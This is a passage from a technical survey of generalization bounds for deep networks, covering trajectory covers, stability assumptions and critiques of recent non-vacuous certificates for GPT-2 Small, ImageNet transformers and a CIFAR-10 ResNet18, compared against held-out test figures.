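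None of the values is a certified bound. The experiments replace $M_l$ with the product of the later layers' spectral norms at the trained weights, but the theorem needs a limit that also holds at the nearby weights with which it compares them. The proved theorem also uses features averaged over the population as well as the sample. To compute the dimension from the sample alone, Li and Xu need two conditions on every layer:

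- In the directions that the sample features use, the population features are at most a constant factor stronger.
- In all other directions, the population features are too weak to matter at scale $\varepsilon$.

Without such conditions, a network could have features that are nearly zero on the training set and large elsewhere. The conditions must hold for all weights within the norm limit and for all scales at once. Li and Xu leave proving this as an open problem.

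### Covers of the training trajectory

For covers restricted to the weights that training visited, Leroux and colleagues show that most bounds have the form

$$\text{largest gap on the trajectory}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of the trajectory}+\text{dependence on the data}+\ln(1/\delta)}n}.$$

The complexity may be the logarithm of a covering number or a fractal dimension, which describes how fast the covering number grows at fine scales. Some of the bounds use PAC-Bayes with a prior over whole sets of weights. This accounts for the set not being fixed in advance, but it adds the second term.

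The dependence term is the hard one to compute. One version compares the probability of a joint event about the data and trajectory with the probability it would have if the two were independent, and takes the logarithm of the largest such ratio over all events. When training is deterministic and the data are continuous, each dataset can produce a different trajectory, which can make the term infinite.

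Recent work replaces the information term with a stability assumption. When $J$ training examples change, then for each point chosen on the old trajectory, the new trajectory must contain a point whose loss on any example differs by at most $\beta_nJ$ on average over the randomness in training. This approach still requires showing that $\beta_n$ is small for the optimiser in use.

### Certificates for networks as trained

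A non-vacuous bound can be only slightly better than the loss from uniform guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, by 14.84 bits per token. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, and the model's measured loss is 7.37 bits. All these figures are for predictions that mix the model's output equally with a uniform guess, which keeps the loss bounded.

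The activations of one layer pass through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites them as combinations of a few features from a list of 24,576. The list is then restricted to 24,399 features that were active on separate calibration text. The complexity term comes from the number of ways to choose such a list, and it accounts for 7 of the certificate's 14.84 bits. Most of those 7 bits come from a crude estimate of that number. Using the exact binomial coefficient would reduce the term to about 1.4 bits and the certificate to about 9.3.

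The certificate uses 70,000 held-out sequences, so applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model's loss would add only about 0.08 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the Hoeffding bound is tighter but argue that theirs offers structural insight. The complexity term gives little support for this, because it is almost the same on English text (6.96 bits) as on random tokens (6.95 bits).

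*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports error bounds for 30 unmodified networks trained on ImageNet. For one large vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2, the bound is 0.3. To compute each bound, Than and Phan divide the input space into regions and add to the training error a margin that depends on how many examples fall in each region.

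But for the 0–1 loss this margin is the same for every model that is wrong somewhere. A lookup table that stores the training labels and answers wrongly everywhere else has a training error of 0. With the same images and regions, its certificate would therefore be no higher than the transformer's, although its population error would be close to 1. So the theorem cannot hold as stated for a model fitted to the same data. For a model tested on images it was not trained on, bounding the error directly from the test results is simpler and tighter.

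*Bound to Disagree* bounds the error of an unmodified network $f$ through a simpler surrogate $h$. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$R(f)\le R(h)+\Pr\big(f(x)\ne h(x)\big).$$

A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term. New unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the second, and they are often much cheaper than labelled examples.

For a ResNet18 with 5.84% test error on CIFAR-10, the resulting bounds range from 17% to 82% at 99% confidence, depending on the surrogate. With a compressed surrogate the bound is 35%, of which 20 percentage points come from the surrogate's own bound and 15 from its disagreement with the ResNet18. With a PAC-Bayes surrogate the bound is 28%, with about half coming from each source.

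The best result, 17%, comes from a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so it relies on a held-out test. The compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates are fairly similar, because their pretraining used at least half of the training set and the remaining data changed them so little that the description takes about 30 bytes and the KL divergence is only 1.6. These bounds therefore do little to explain why the original ResNet18 generalises.

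The table compares the bounds with what a held-out test of the same predictor would give. The held-out figures assume 4,096 prompts for the language model adapters, 70,000 sequences for GPT-2 Small, 50,000 images for the vision transformer and 9,000 for the ResNet18.

| Source | Certified predictor | Reported bound | Held-out test |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Noisy networks, two-class MNIST | 16–22% error | about 3% |
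| Zhu and colleagues | Language model with a tiny adapter | 6–11 points below measured accuracy | 2 points below |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | GPT-2 Small, mixed with guessing | 14.84 bits | below 8 bits |
| Than and Phan | Vision transformer, ImageNet | 30% error (proof in doubt) | about 20.5% |
| *Bound to Disagree* | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 17–82% error | about 6.5% |
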